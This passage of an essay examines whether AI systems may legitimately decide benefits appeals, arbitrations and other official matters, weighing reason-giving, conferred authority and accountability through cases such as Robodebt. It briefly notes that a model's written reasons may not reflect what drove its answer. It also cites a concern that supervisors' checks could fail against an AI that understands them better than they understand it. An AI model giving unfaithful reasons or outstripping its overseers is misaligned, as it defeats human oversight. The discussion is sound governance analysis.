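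Even a system trained only to predict might make its predictions by applying rules. Afrouzi makes a similar point in defence of human judges. He says that activity in nerve cells is not legal reasoning, but that legal reasoning can exist at a higher level of description. A defender of AI could say the same about the arithmetic inside a model. Afrouzi replies that in software the statistical process is itself the higher level. This may be true of some systems, but it doesn't follow from their being computers. He assumes it at the start by limiting his argument to technology that decides by correlation (and perhaps causal inference).

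The office could test the assumption by changing the earnings limit in the system's instructions from £400 to £430, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the decisions change in the right cases. If they do, and also do so for limits that no earlier ruling has used, the rule is affecting the system's decisions much as it would affect an officer's if he applied it mechanically. We would say that a nervous trainee was applying the rule even if she decided by asking herself what her supervisor would do. So the system may be applying the rule too, even if, as Afrouzi could object, it is only predicting what an officer would do under the new limit.

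Afrouzi's argument holds for the syntax monster because he stipulated how the monster decides, but it does not establish the same conclusion about reasoning models. They may not meet his standard, particularly on questions that call for judgement, but finding out requires evidence about what drives their decisions. The steps a model writes down are not enough evidence on their own, since they may not be the steps that produced its answer.

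### Human judges are opaque too

Chomanski's main reply to Danaher is that we are comparing real machines with ideal people. He imagines a queen, Oona, who tries criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A court sage begins to advise her. The sage never explains her opinions, but independent auditors find that the queen is more accurate with the advice.

Chomanski then compares two further developments. In one, Oona acquires a knack for judging that she cannot put into words. In the other, the auditors find that the sage does better alone than the two do together, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski argues that if both are equally accurate and equally hard to explain, anyone who would welcome the knack should also welcome the deference. By the same reasoning, officials may sometimes defer to an opaque algorithm that is more accurate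 than they are.

He also cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, who found that judges' stated reasons for their sentences did not reliably reflect what had influenced them. In one study of bail decisions they reviewed, judges said they had considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions.

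This evidence damages Danaher's argument more than Afrouzi's. A judge who just follows the prosecutor is still applying a rule, though a crude one, and that is enough for Afrouzi. But a defendant who reads the ruling can't examine its real grounds, as Danaher's view requires. Afrouzi replies that if human judges also had no legal basis for their decisions, this would discredit the courts without justifying the use of machines. He is less sure about juries, which give no reasons and deliberate in secret. He suggests, among other things, that jurors decide only facts, which need no legal or moral rationale, but he recognizes that this might allow AI jurors.

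A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the decision. If a judge refuses bail and gives as the reason that the defendant has no family nearby, when in fact his mother lives nearby, an appeal court can correct the mistake even if the judge had a different motive. People can check an AI system's written reasons in the same way, so the value of having reasons to check is no general ground for preferring human judges. Anyone who wants to know the actual grounds for a decision can object that neither a judge's stated reasons nor an AI system's reliably reveal them, but may find the software easier to investigate, since testers can rerun cases in the way Volokh described.

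Chomanski also suggests that voters have little to lose from opaque algorithms, because most of them already don't understand government decisions. But Lazar's argument requires only that competent people who investigate can find out what they need to know, even if most people never investigate. A few lawyers and reporters may be enough to expose a bad system.

### Published rules and review

If individual explanations are often unreliable, a government might justify the system as a whole instead. Pamuk proposes that officials do this in language the public can understand, using standards settled politically. They would have to defend how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and the public would need to know who was responsible for the system. The benefits office could publish the rules its system applies, the error rates for different groups of claimants, and its reasons for accepting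 more wrongful refusals to prevent wrongful payments, or the reverse.

This would help voters decide whether to keep the system, but a claimant would also need a review of her own case to learn whether she was one of the 5% whose decisions were wrong. Afrouzi objects that a human judge who properly reviewed every AI decision would make the AI redundant, and that everyone who lost would have grounds to appeal. He overstates the work involved, because if half of the 10,000 claimants lost and all of them asked for a review, officers would rehear 5,000 cases, half the original number. His concern that tired or overworked reviewers will simply approve what the system wrote is harder to answer.

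Supporters of the publicity argument can accept some opaque systems if the decision to adopt them is itself public and reasoned, and if citizens can appeal to a non-automated body that gives reasons. The second condition is a problem for the invented office, because its only job is to decide appeals.

### The verdict on the benefits office

On this view, the office should not yet replace its officers. The system writes clear reasons, but nobody has shown that its decisions are based on them, and the office has not said who would hear a further appeal.

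The missing evidence matters most when a case depends on judgement. If the system records a claimant's earnings as £450, she can check the figure against her payslip, so it matters little how the system produced it. But she has no comparable record to check when the system rejects her account of losing her job as not credible, and she needs to know whether something irrelevant, such as her spelling, affected the result.

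Reasons that people can examine also affect how many mistakes get corrected. Suppose the officers' reasons are good enough for claimants to find and reverse half of the 800 wrong decisions, leaving 400. If the system's reasons are polished but misleading, claimants might reverse only 10% of its 500 mistakes, leaving 450, which is more than the officers' total even though the system made fewer mistakes initially. With these figures, claimants would have to catch at least 20% of the system's mistakes for it to match the officers. (The real shares would probably be lower for both, since people seldom challenge a mistake in their favour.) The office should therefore measure both how many wrong decisions it makes and how many remain after claimants have had a chance to challenge them.

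## The view that authority must be conferred

Suppose the benefits office has two copies of its system running. They have the same internal state, decide every appeal the same way and write the same reasons. The minister appointed the first copy under her statutory powers. A technician started the second on his own initiative and connected it to the payments database. A claimant whose appeal goes to the technician's copy gets the same ruling that the minister's copy would have given. On this view, the ruling still doesn't bind the claimant, because nobody with the right to appoint a decision-maker appointed that copy.

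### Two identical successors

McFadzean's *Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)* (2026), a self-published project that credits the chatbot ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, reports a software version of this case. A program hands over control only to a successor whose digital certificate traces back to a signer the program trusts. In the main experiment, two successors had identical internal states and behaviour, and only the signers of their certificates differed. The successor with the trusted signer took over and carried out five steps, while the program rejected the other before it could act. In another experiment, revoking the authorisation partway through a handover stopped the successor from taking over, without needing its cooperation.

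A companion post, *Authority Without Identity*, concludes that behavioural equivalence does not imply legitimacy. That may well be true, but the experiment can't show it. The program rejected the second successor because its designers had programmed it to check signatures. If they had programmed it to accept any successor with a high enough test score, it would have accepted both. The experiment shows that a computer can enforce a rule about appointment, but not whether the rule is a good one. It also can't show that the trusted signer had any right to appoint anyone, since a thief with the minister's key could produce a valid certificate. McFadzean accepts some of these limits, and says the tests do not establish resistance to impersonation or adequacy for real-world governance, among other things.

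### An impostor who does the job well

Suppose a man forges a letter of appointment, starts work at the benefits office and decides 500 appeals, getting 5% of them wrong. He is more accurate than his colleagues, but the office would surely dismiss him when it discovered the forgery.

An impostor's decisions might lack authority only because he lied, or because nobody had checked his ability. But suppose a retired officer with an excellent record openly sits down at an empty desk and starts deciding appeals. She has deceived nobody and everyone knows she is competent, but her letter stopping a claimant's payments still has no official force.

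Someone who thinks equal performance is enough can explain, without appealing to a special right to decide, why only an appointed decision-maker's rulings count. If every competent person could issue rulings, a claimant might receive two contradictory ones, so there has to be a rule about whose ruling counts. This is a good reason to have some rule of appointment, but it leaves open who should make the appointments. A rule that let the software company choose the decision-maker would prevent contradictory rulings just as well. To object to that rule, we need an account of who is entitled to confer the power to decide.

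(Courts in common-law countries sometimes uphold the past rulings of an official whose appointment turns out to have been defective, because people have relied on them. This protects those people without accepting that the official had the right to decide.)

### Consent

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of the right to use automated systems to make decisions about people: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. They don't expect any single source to suit every case.

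The argument for consent starts from the idea that people should be free to run their own lives. If you choose to let someone decide for you, you are using your freedom, so her power over you doesn't restrict it. But consent has this effect only if you know what you are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative.

People often know too little about an automated system to consent to it. They may not know that it is making decisions about them, or they may know but not understand how it works. Stone and Mittelstadt think that informed consent arguably also requires knowing what data developers trained the system on, how the institution uses it alongside its other procedures, and what results to expect. They doubt that better technical explanations will ever give everyone this knowledge.

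This standard may be too demanding. Patients can consent to anaesthetics without understanding the pharmacology if they know the risks and the alternatives. Similarly, a claimant could understand how often the system and the officers make mistakes, and know that she may choose an officer instead.

Lack of choice is the more serious problem. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use a risk-scoring tool. Sometimes every provider in a sector uses such systems, or the only one that doesn't, such as a school that admits pupils without an algorithm, is too far away. Poor people generally have fewer alternatives, so if consent were the only source of legitimacy, they would be subject to illegitimate systems more often than rich people. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify systems that make less important decisions, where people can reasonably go without what is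 offered.

### Public reason and democratic authorisation

If claimants can't meaningfully consent, perhaps the office can justify the system with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has proposed something like this. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls intended this kind of justification, which he called public reason, for constitutional fundamentals such as basic liberties, because people agree about those often enough for it to settle questions. It settles far fewer questions about the design of a particular system. For example, a system that predicts reoffending can be set to detain fewer harmless people or to release fewer dangerous ones, and reasonable people disagree about the right balance. Public reason could rule out a benefits system that penalised members of one religion, but it probably couldn't settle how many wrongful refusals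 are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful payment.

They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation because it doesn't need people to agree. Anyone who lives with others has to accept some limits on her freedom, but she can object if other people have more say than she does over those limits. If every citizen has equal influence over whether to create a power, then even those who vote against it have not had it imposed on them by their superiors.

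One worry is that representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny in suggesting that institutions can reduce this gap through fair elections, clear policy commitments and ways to contest what representatives do. Another worry is that voters know little about software. But legislatures already license insurers, set their capital requirements and forbid them to discriminate, without setting individual premiums. They could authorise automated systems in the same way, setting the limits and leaving technical choices to experts.

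The hardest problem for this view is that rich and well-connected people have more political influence in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process can still confer some. That seems right, but unequal influence matters a good deal for benefits claimants, who tend to be poor and are usually a minority. A legislature could authorise a system that treats them badly, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democratic authorisation doesn't guarantee fair results.

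Democratic authorisation also suggests where a chain of appointments can end. *Authority Without Identity* leaves open who authorises the person with the power to revoke an authorisation, and the same question could be asked about whoever does so, without end. In a democracy the chain leads back from the officer to the minister, then to the legislature and finally to the citizens, whose claim to an equal say doesn't depend on anyone having appointed them.

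### When an existing power needs fresh authority

The manager of the benefits office might say that she needs no new authority, because a statute already lets the office decide appeals and she is only changing how it does so. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that an employer with a legitimate power to hire doesn't always need new permission to use software for hiring. But they argue that a change in either the parties or the power creates a new relationship, which needs its own justification.

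Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When courts used it in deciding whom to detain before trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. The judges' power also changed, because they could now rely on scores that were hard to understand. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI creates no new need for legitimation when it is added to a system that was already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that he addresses the amount of coercion, but the question is who has power over whom.

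Their principle needs some limit, because otherwise the office would need a new statute every time it hired an officer. The obvious one is that an authorisation can cover a class of people. The statute that created the officers' posts sets out how to fill them, so it covers next year's recruits, but it doesn't obviously cover a company whose engineers decide how much evidence the system needs before it accepts a claimant's account.

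The same test could apply to software updates. Correcting how the system reads dates would need no new authority. An update that prevented wrongful payments but turned away honest claimants more often would need it, because it would change how the power affects the people subject to it, unless the original authorisation allowed for that change.

### Passing on a delegated power

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate. The rule has many exceptions, since no minister can sign every letter, but the concern behind it is sensible. A legislature that gives a power to a minister has agreed to let that minister use it, but hasn't necessarily agreed to anyone the minister might choose.

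Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in US administrative law, which controls the agencies that Congress creates. His own subject is using AI to govern AI, and his legal examples concern Congress delegating to an agency, so it takes a further step to apply them to an agency delegating to software. He draws several rules from them:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to decide appeals well would say too little, whereas a statute that defines who qualifies for a benefit gives real guidance.
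- On questions of major importance, Congress must delegate explicitly. Replacing every officer who hears appeals might be such a question, in which case a general power to "administer benefits" would not cover it.
- Agencies must give the true reasons for their actions, and not plausible ones that they thought of afterwards.
- When they make rules, they must notify the public and consider its comments.

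The rule about true reasons shows how procedure can make up for a lack of expertise. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency set the right safety limit, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and explained itself. Caputo suggests similar checks for AI systems. He is optimistic that tools for inspecting these systems could eventually let us learn more about their reasons than we can about a human agency's.

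Software differs from an agency, though, in how it handles unclear instructions. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an organisation that develops digital identity standards, point out that a human delegate can notice an ambiguity and ask about it. Software tends to do whatever its permissions allow, and those permissions may leave out conditions in the original grant. For example, a minister may allow a system to decide only appeals that contain no disputed medical evidence, but its login credentials may let it issue rulings in any appeal.

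Bucci and Lu therefore recommend that each delegate receive only the power it needs, and that people be able to trace every action back to the original grant. Suppose the legislature lets the minister decide all appeals, and she lets the office decide those worth less than £5,000. The office might then let the system decide the ones that depend only on earnings records. It couldn't let the system decide an appeal worth £10,000, however accurate the system was, because the office itself has no power to decide that appeal.

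### Mateescu's conditions for delegation

Mateescu proposes conditions for legitimate delegation to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel for a user. Four of them translate fairly well to the benefits office. (The fifth, that people keep the skills they need to supervise the work, matters most if the office ever wants the role back.)

| Condition | For a user's AI agent | For the benefits office |
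| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | The user chooses which activities to hand over, and can suspend or revoke the choice. Accepting general terms of service is not enough. | A statute lets a system decide appeals, and the minister can suspend it. |
| Bounded scope | The agent has clear limits, such as a spending cap, and needs new permission to exceed them. | The system decides only certain kinds of appeal and sends the rest to an officer. |
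| Intelligible oversight | The user can find out what the agent did, under what authority and why, without understanding its inner workings. | Inspectors can trace any ruling to the rule and evidence behind it. |
| Contestability | The user can interrupt the agent, change what it does or refuse. | The claimant can have someone else reconsider her appeal. |

A user who sends an agent to book a flight gives it permission, supervises it and suffers if it books the wrong one, but in the benefits office the legislature gives permission, the office supervises and the claimant suffers from mistakes. A system could therefore stay within its limits and satisfy the minister while leaving claimants with no way to challenge it. Being able to challenge a system matters more in a public office because the people harmed by its mistakes can't switch it off.

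### Arbitration as a test of consent

Consent could most plausibly give an AI authority in arbitration, where two parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute. Volokh suggested testing AI judges there. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers such cases, opened an "AI arbitrator" to the public. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service handles only construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

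Unless both parties opt in, they get an ordinary arbitration. They submit their documents and correct the system's summaries of them. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The association's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, explains that the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, so they can't tell how much of the final award is the human's work.

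The same page says that the system does not decide cases on its own. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to the system making a "preliminary decision" that the human reviews, validates and finalises. This role goes well beyond summarising documents. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had not published firm guidance on how closely the human must review the draft.

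The lawsuit LaPaglia v. Valve shows what the parties' agreement adds. The plaintiff accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A federal court dismissed the lawsuit in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether an arbitrator may do this. If the accusation was true, ChatGPT may have done no more than the association's system does. But the plaintiff had agreed to a human arbitrator, while users of the association's system agree to have software make a preliminary decision.

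Some lawmakers want to limit such delegation. A California bill, SB 574, would bar arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable. If so, the bill would override the agreement of two willing parties. The state Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026).

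The AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%, but it had already published those figures before the launch, as "early testing", in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%, but that estimate isn't based on completed awards either.

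The slow start doesn't prove that most people dislike the idea. If half of all parties were willing to use the system, and their opponents' views were independent of theirs, only a quarter of disputes would have two willing parties.

### When refusing costs time or money

A builder waiting for payment may choose the AI arbitrator because she can't afford ordinary arbitration, which is slower and more expensive. That doesn't automatically make her consent invalid. Before the service existed, ordinary arbitration was her only option. As long as it remains available on reasonable terms, the faster service gives her another choice without putting her under new pressure.

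This defence gets weaker if the institution lets the human alternative deteriorate. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries about a two-tier system in which high-value disputes get careful human attention while low-value ones go to AI. People with small claims might still sign a consent form, but they could no longer realistically refuse.

The association also expects to move into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Businesses in those fields often put arbitration clauses in standard contracts. Since parties can agree to the AI arbitrator in advance, an employee might accept it with her other terms of employment on her first day, years before she has a dispute. She may not notice the clause, and she probably can't negotiate it the way two construction companies with lawyers can.

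The benefits office could let claimants choose between the system and an officer, but long waits for an officer could undermine that choice. Suppose 20% of the 10,000 claimants choose an officer in the first year. Those 2,000 appeals need only four officers, so the office dismisses the other sixteen. If 40% choose an officer the next year, the four officers will receive 4,000 appeals and finish half of them, leaving a backlog that would take them another year to clear. A claimant who needs the money for rent will then have little choice but to use the system. To prevent this, the office would have to guarantee a maximum wait for an officer and employ enough officers to meet it.

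### Valid appointments of bad systems

Someone with the right to make an appointment can still make a terrible one. If the legislature properly authorised a benefits system that got 30% of appeals wrong, the system would make 3,000 wrong decisions a year, compared with the officers' 800. If authority depends only on appointment, this system would have it and a far better one without a statute would not, which seems to give too much weight to formalities.

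Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, describe the underlying disagreement between theories that base legitimacy on the will of the citizens and theories that base it on whether decisions are correct. Basing legitimacy only on correctness leaves citizens out, because a decision could be legitimate even if nobody subject to it had endorsed it in any way. But a theory based only on will has trouble with the 30% system. Rubel and colleagues prefer a hybrid, based on work by the philosopher Fabienne Peter.

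Supporters of conferred authority can deal with part of the problem by making competence a condition of the grant. A statute could authorise only systems that make fewer mistakes than the officers in an independent annual test. A system that failed would have no authority under the statute, just as a doctor who loses her licence can no longer prescribe.

This doesn't help if the legislature sets no standard. Defenders of the view could say that the 30% system still has authority and that citizens should vote out the people responsible. But that does little for a claimant who has lost her income and has to wait for the next election. It seems better to say that a valid appointment is necessary for authority but not sufficient, and that no legislature has the right to subject people to a decision-maker it knows to be grossly incompetent. Defenders then have to say how much incompetence is too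 much, which appointment alone can't settle.

### The verdict on the benefits office

The office manager may not replace the officers on her own authority. However accurate the system is, it lacks the authority to decide appeals, just as the retired officer at the empty desk does. Buying the system doesn't confer that authority, because the company that sells it never had the power to decide appeals.

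A legislature could authorise the replacement. It would need to state explicitly that a system may decide appeals, and specify which ones, how accurate the system must be, who may suspend it and how claimants can challenge it. A minister's announcement would be enough only if existing law already let her appoint software. Albania's decision to give an AI system the title of minister raises the same question of whether existing law allowed the appointment.

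If authority is conferred, there is also an answer to give the 460 people whose appeals an officer would have decided correctly but the system decides wrongly. Under the manager's plan, someone with no right to do so has given up correct decisions in their cases for correct decisions in other people's. If the legislature authorises the system, representatives they helped elect have made that trade openly and can reverse it. The 460 still lose their payments or their appeals by mistake, so they have good reason to ask who will correct the mistakes.

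## The view that someone must answer for the decisions

Suppose the legislature has properly authorised an AI system to decide benefits claims, and the system wrongly stops a claimant's payments. If an officer had made the mistake, he would have had to explain why he rejected her evidence, and his manager could have reversed the decision and disciplined him. Supporters of this view think that answering for decisions in these ways is part of holding the role. They say the system may not replace the officers unless somebody answers for its decisions in similar ways, however accurate it is and whoever authorised it.

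### Explaining, correcting and bearing the consequences

Software is often easier to correct than a person. Engineers who find that it misreads weekly payslips can fix the problem for every later claimant, whereas the office would have to retrain 20 officers. Software can also produce written reasons for its decisions, though these may not be the real ones. But it can't bear consequences, because it has no salary, reputation or career to lose.

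Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, similarly distinguish answerability from accountability. People can make a system answerable by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance. Accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility for how a power is used, and that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

A program works consistently without the fear of dismissal that helps to keep officers careful, but the people who choose, configure and maintain it can still be careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to prevent harm, and that their victims are less likely to receive compensation. Victims with no fair target for their anger may also feel helpless or look for a scapegoat.

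### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. A programmer who moved into philosophy, he reasoned as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
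2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

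If a candle burns normally and sets your house on fire, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say the lift had changed its own settings and could not have learned without making some mistakes. Matthias doubts we will give up such machines, so he thinks morality and the law must address this gap in responsibility.

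The third step doesn't quite fit the benefits system, because the office could stop the system from learning once it starts work. But its decisions in individual cases would still be hard to predict, so a version of the argument applies.

The fourth step is weaker. The manager can't predict which appeals the system will get wrong, but she knows it will get about 500 a year wrong. Because she knows this, she is responsible for choosing to run the system and for whether claimants can get its mistakes put right, even if she isn't to blame for a particular mistake. Matthias says that a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against error, but he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

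*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the range of responses to his argument, from philosophers who think nobody can close the gap to those who think existing institutions can cope with it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes the second view, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that it wouldn't necessarily be a problem if they did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that both sides focus too much on blame. The benefits manager could accept the blame for a mistake and still be unable to tell the claimant why it happened. The agency might be unable to explain its policy to the legislature because a private contractor made the important choices. The contractor's engineers might care only about technical performance and never see protecting claimants as part of their job. These problems can arise even without a machine that learns, wherever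 so many people contribute to a result that nobody seems responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin and colleagues argue that a human must take part in making some government decisions, however good the software becomes. They call these the Non-Delegable Core: decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that supervising the system from a distance or reviewing its outputs is not enough.

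Engin and colleagues think that authority must be traceable to a person who can bear responsibility, and that a chain of authority ending in software doesn't lead to such a person. Their argument doesn't depend on people judging better than machines, which they treat as an open question. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, whereas Engin and colleagues' argument would apply even to a computer that had both.

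One objection is that people wrote the rules the system follows, so its decisions are really theirs. Engin and colleagues reply that the core includes decisions that no rule written in advance can settle. Suppose the law lets a claimant keep her benefit if she left her job for "good cause", and she left because her new shifts clashed with her father's dialysis. If no rule covers this reason and the system rejects it, no human has considered whether it should count.

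They also reject using a second AI system to check the first, because that lengthens the chain without putting a person at the end of it. They think the strongest objection is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these are real gains, but say the gains improve what the system does without changing who answers for it.

The argument is strongest in the dialysis example. But Engin and colleagues move from saying that someone must be accountable for a decision to saying that someone must take part in making it. Their own model of traditional accountability is a minister who is responsible for every decision made under her authority, and whom parliament can remove. She never sees most of those decisions. If she can answer for an officer's ruling that she hasn't read, it is unclear why she can't answer for a program's.

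Supporters of this view could reply that the officer can answer too, so blame can go to the person who deserves it. This is an advantage of having officers, but it doesn't show that nobody answers for the program. A human could also settle the meaning of "good cause" when a claimant asks for a review, as long as the claimant knows she can ask and gets a hearing before the rent is due.

Engin and colleagues are more convincing about harms that appear only across many decisions. A benefits system might rate statements as slightly less credible when they are written in poor English. This would not be visible in any single ruling, and even an officer who took part in every one might never notice it. They want an institution with the power to monitor and correct the overall results. This seems right, and it doesn't require a human in every appeal.

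### Companies, insurers and named officers

Long before AI, institutions answered for harms that no single person caused. If a train crashes because of poor maintenance, a rushed timetable and a confusing signal, the railway company may have to pay damages even if no employee did anything bad enough to deserve dismissal. The law sometimes goes further and imposes strict liability, under which a company must pay for a harm whether or not it was at fault. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias himself now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

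A legislature could make the benefits office strictly liable for the system's mistakes. Suppose half of its 500 wrong decisions each year go against claimants, and each of those costs a claimant £3,000. The office would owe £750,000 a year, and reducing the error rate from 5% to 4% would save it £150,000. But it would pay only for the mistakes that were discovered. If claimants discovered one in ten, the office would owe £75,000, and the same improvement would save it only £15,000. It might then save more by making appeals harder than by improving its decisions. Strict liability therefore works well only if claimants can find mistakes and take them to someone independent.

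Insurance would make sure the money was available. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways society shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so he would probably say that insurance helps us live with the gap without closing it. An insurer might charge a careless software company more, which would give it a reason to improve. In a public agency, though, taxpayers would pay the premium, and the official who chose the system might not notice an increase.

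Naming an officer who must answer for the system would do more to close the gap, because she could explain the decisions, order corrections and lose her job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability rules alone, since these can compensate victims without changing how engineers and managers understand their duties.

Agencies can answer for the system only if they understand it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that legislatures can delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. The paper raises the concern that these checks would fail with an AI system that understood its supervisors much better than they understood it.

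Officials have already failed to supervise much simpler software. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess disabled people's care needs in 2016 and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in federal court that they didn't know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its mistakes. The court ordered the state to stop using it, so the agency could be corrected, but it couldn't explain its decisions. Calo and Citron think this inability threatens the agency's claim to power, because legislatures give agencies power largely for their expertise.

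### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to make anyone answer for an automated system. The scheme was built around a division rather than a modern AI model. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided people's yearly incomes from tax records by 26 and compared the results with the incomes they had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the department automatically raised a debt.

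This made no sense for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a student earned nothing for half the year while she received benefits, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had correctly reported no income.

*Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. (Information Age gives a higher figure of 526,000 people, but that counts everyone who received a debt notice.)

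The government and its watchdogs responded slowly:

- **2016:** By the end of the year, the scheme faced heavy public criticism.
- **November 2019:** The government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income.
- **2020:** It settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging.
- **July 2023:** A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, published its findings and 57 recommendations.
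- **June 2024:** By this time, the Public Service Commissioner had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their obligations, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.
- **March 2026:** The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had at first declined to investigate, found that two of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

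According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, in 2015 one of the two intentionally misled officials who were preparing a Cabinet submission, and in 2017 the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Although the investigation produced a fuller account of what had happened, NACC didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence and a criminal court couldn't use key admissions from the investigation.

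One of the four people NACC cleared was Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice misleading advice. As prime minister he had apologised in Parliament without admitting legal liability, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. The government had taken A$11,500 from one woman's bank account without warning, and she told Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) that the lack of criminal charges was no surprise.

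Matthias's argument doesn't explain this failure, because anybody could have predicted the effect of dividing by 26. Robodebt is a problem of many hands, made worse by dishonesty. Someone who favours AI decisions could fairly say that people chose the unlawful method and covered it up, so the case gives no reason to prefer human officials. But Engin and colleagues note that the scheme progressively removed human review of the debt notices. Officers checking individual files might have noticed that students were said to owe money for weeks in which they hadn't worked, though their managers might still have ignored them.

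The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed, and that departments explain in plain language how the automation works and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider having a body audit the systems, and that it change the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads. The benefits office should learn from this last recommendation, because naming a responsible officer achieves little if she can avoid the consequences by resigning.

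### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system to help find fraudulent claims for childcare benefits. Unlike Robodebt, the system learned from data, but it was much simpler than a modern AI model. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, write in an opinion article that it wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud. It treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. The authority told parents to repay tens of thousands of euros that they didn't owe, some families lost their homes, and more than 2,000 children went into state care.

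The accusations began many years before 2021, the date the article gives for them. That was the year Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal. The article also overstates the software's role by saying that the harm was built into the system's design. The design may explain why certain families came under suspicion, but people still demanded the money and took the children away.

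Political accountability can punish the people at the top while leaving others to explain and correct the decisions. A whole government resigning is about as far as such accountability goes, yet the resignation gave individual families neither an explanation of why officials had suspected them nor their money back. Voters could also have removed Rutte at the election two months later, but his party won and he remained prime minister.

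### The person who checks and signs

Governments often try to avoid these problems by having a person approve each decision, and some laws now require human oversight. Matthias anticipated this approach in a footnote about a system for diagnosing lung cancer, where he wrote that nobody would need the machines if every one of them could have a human expert to check it.

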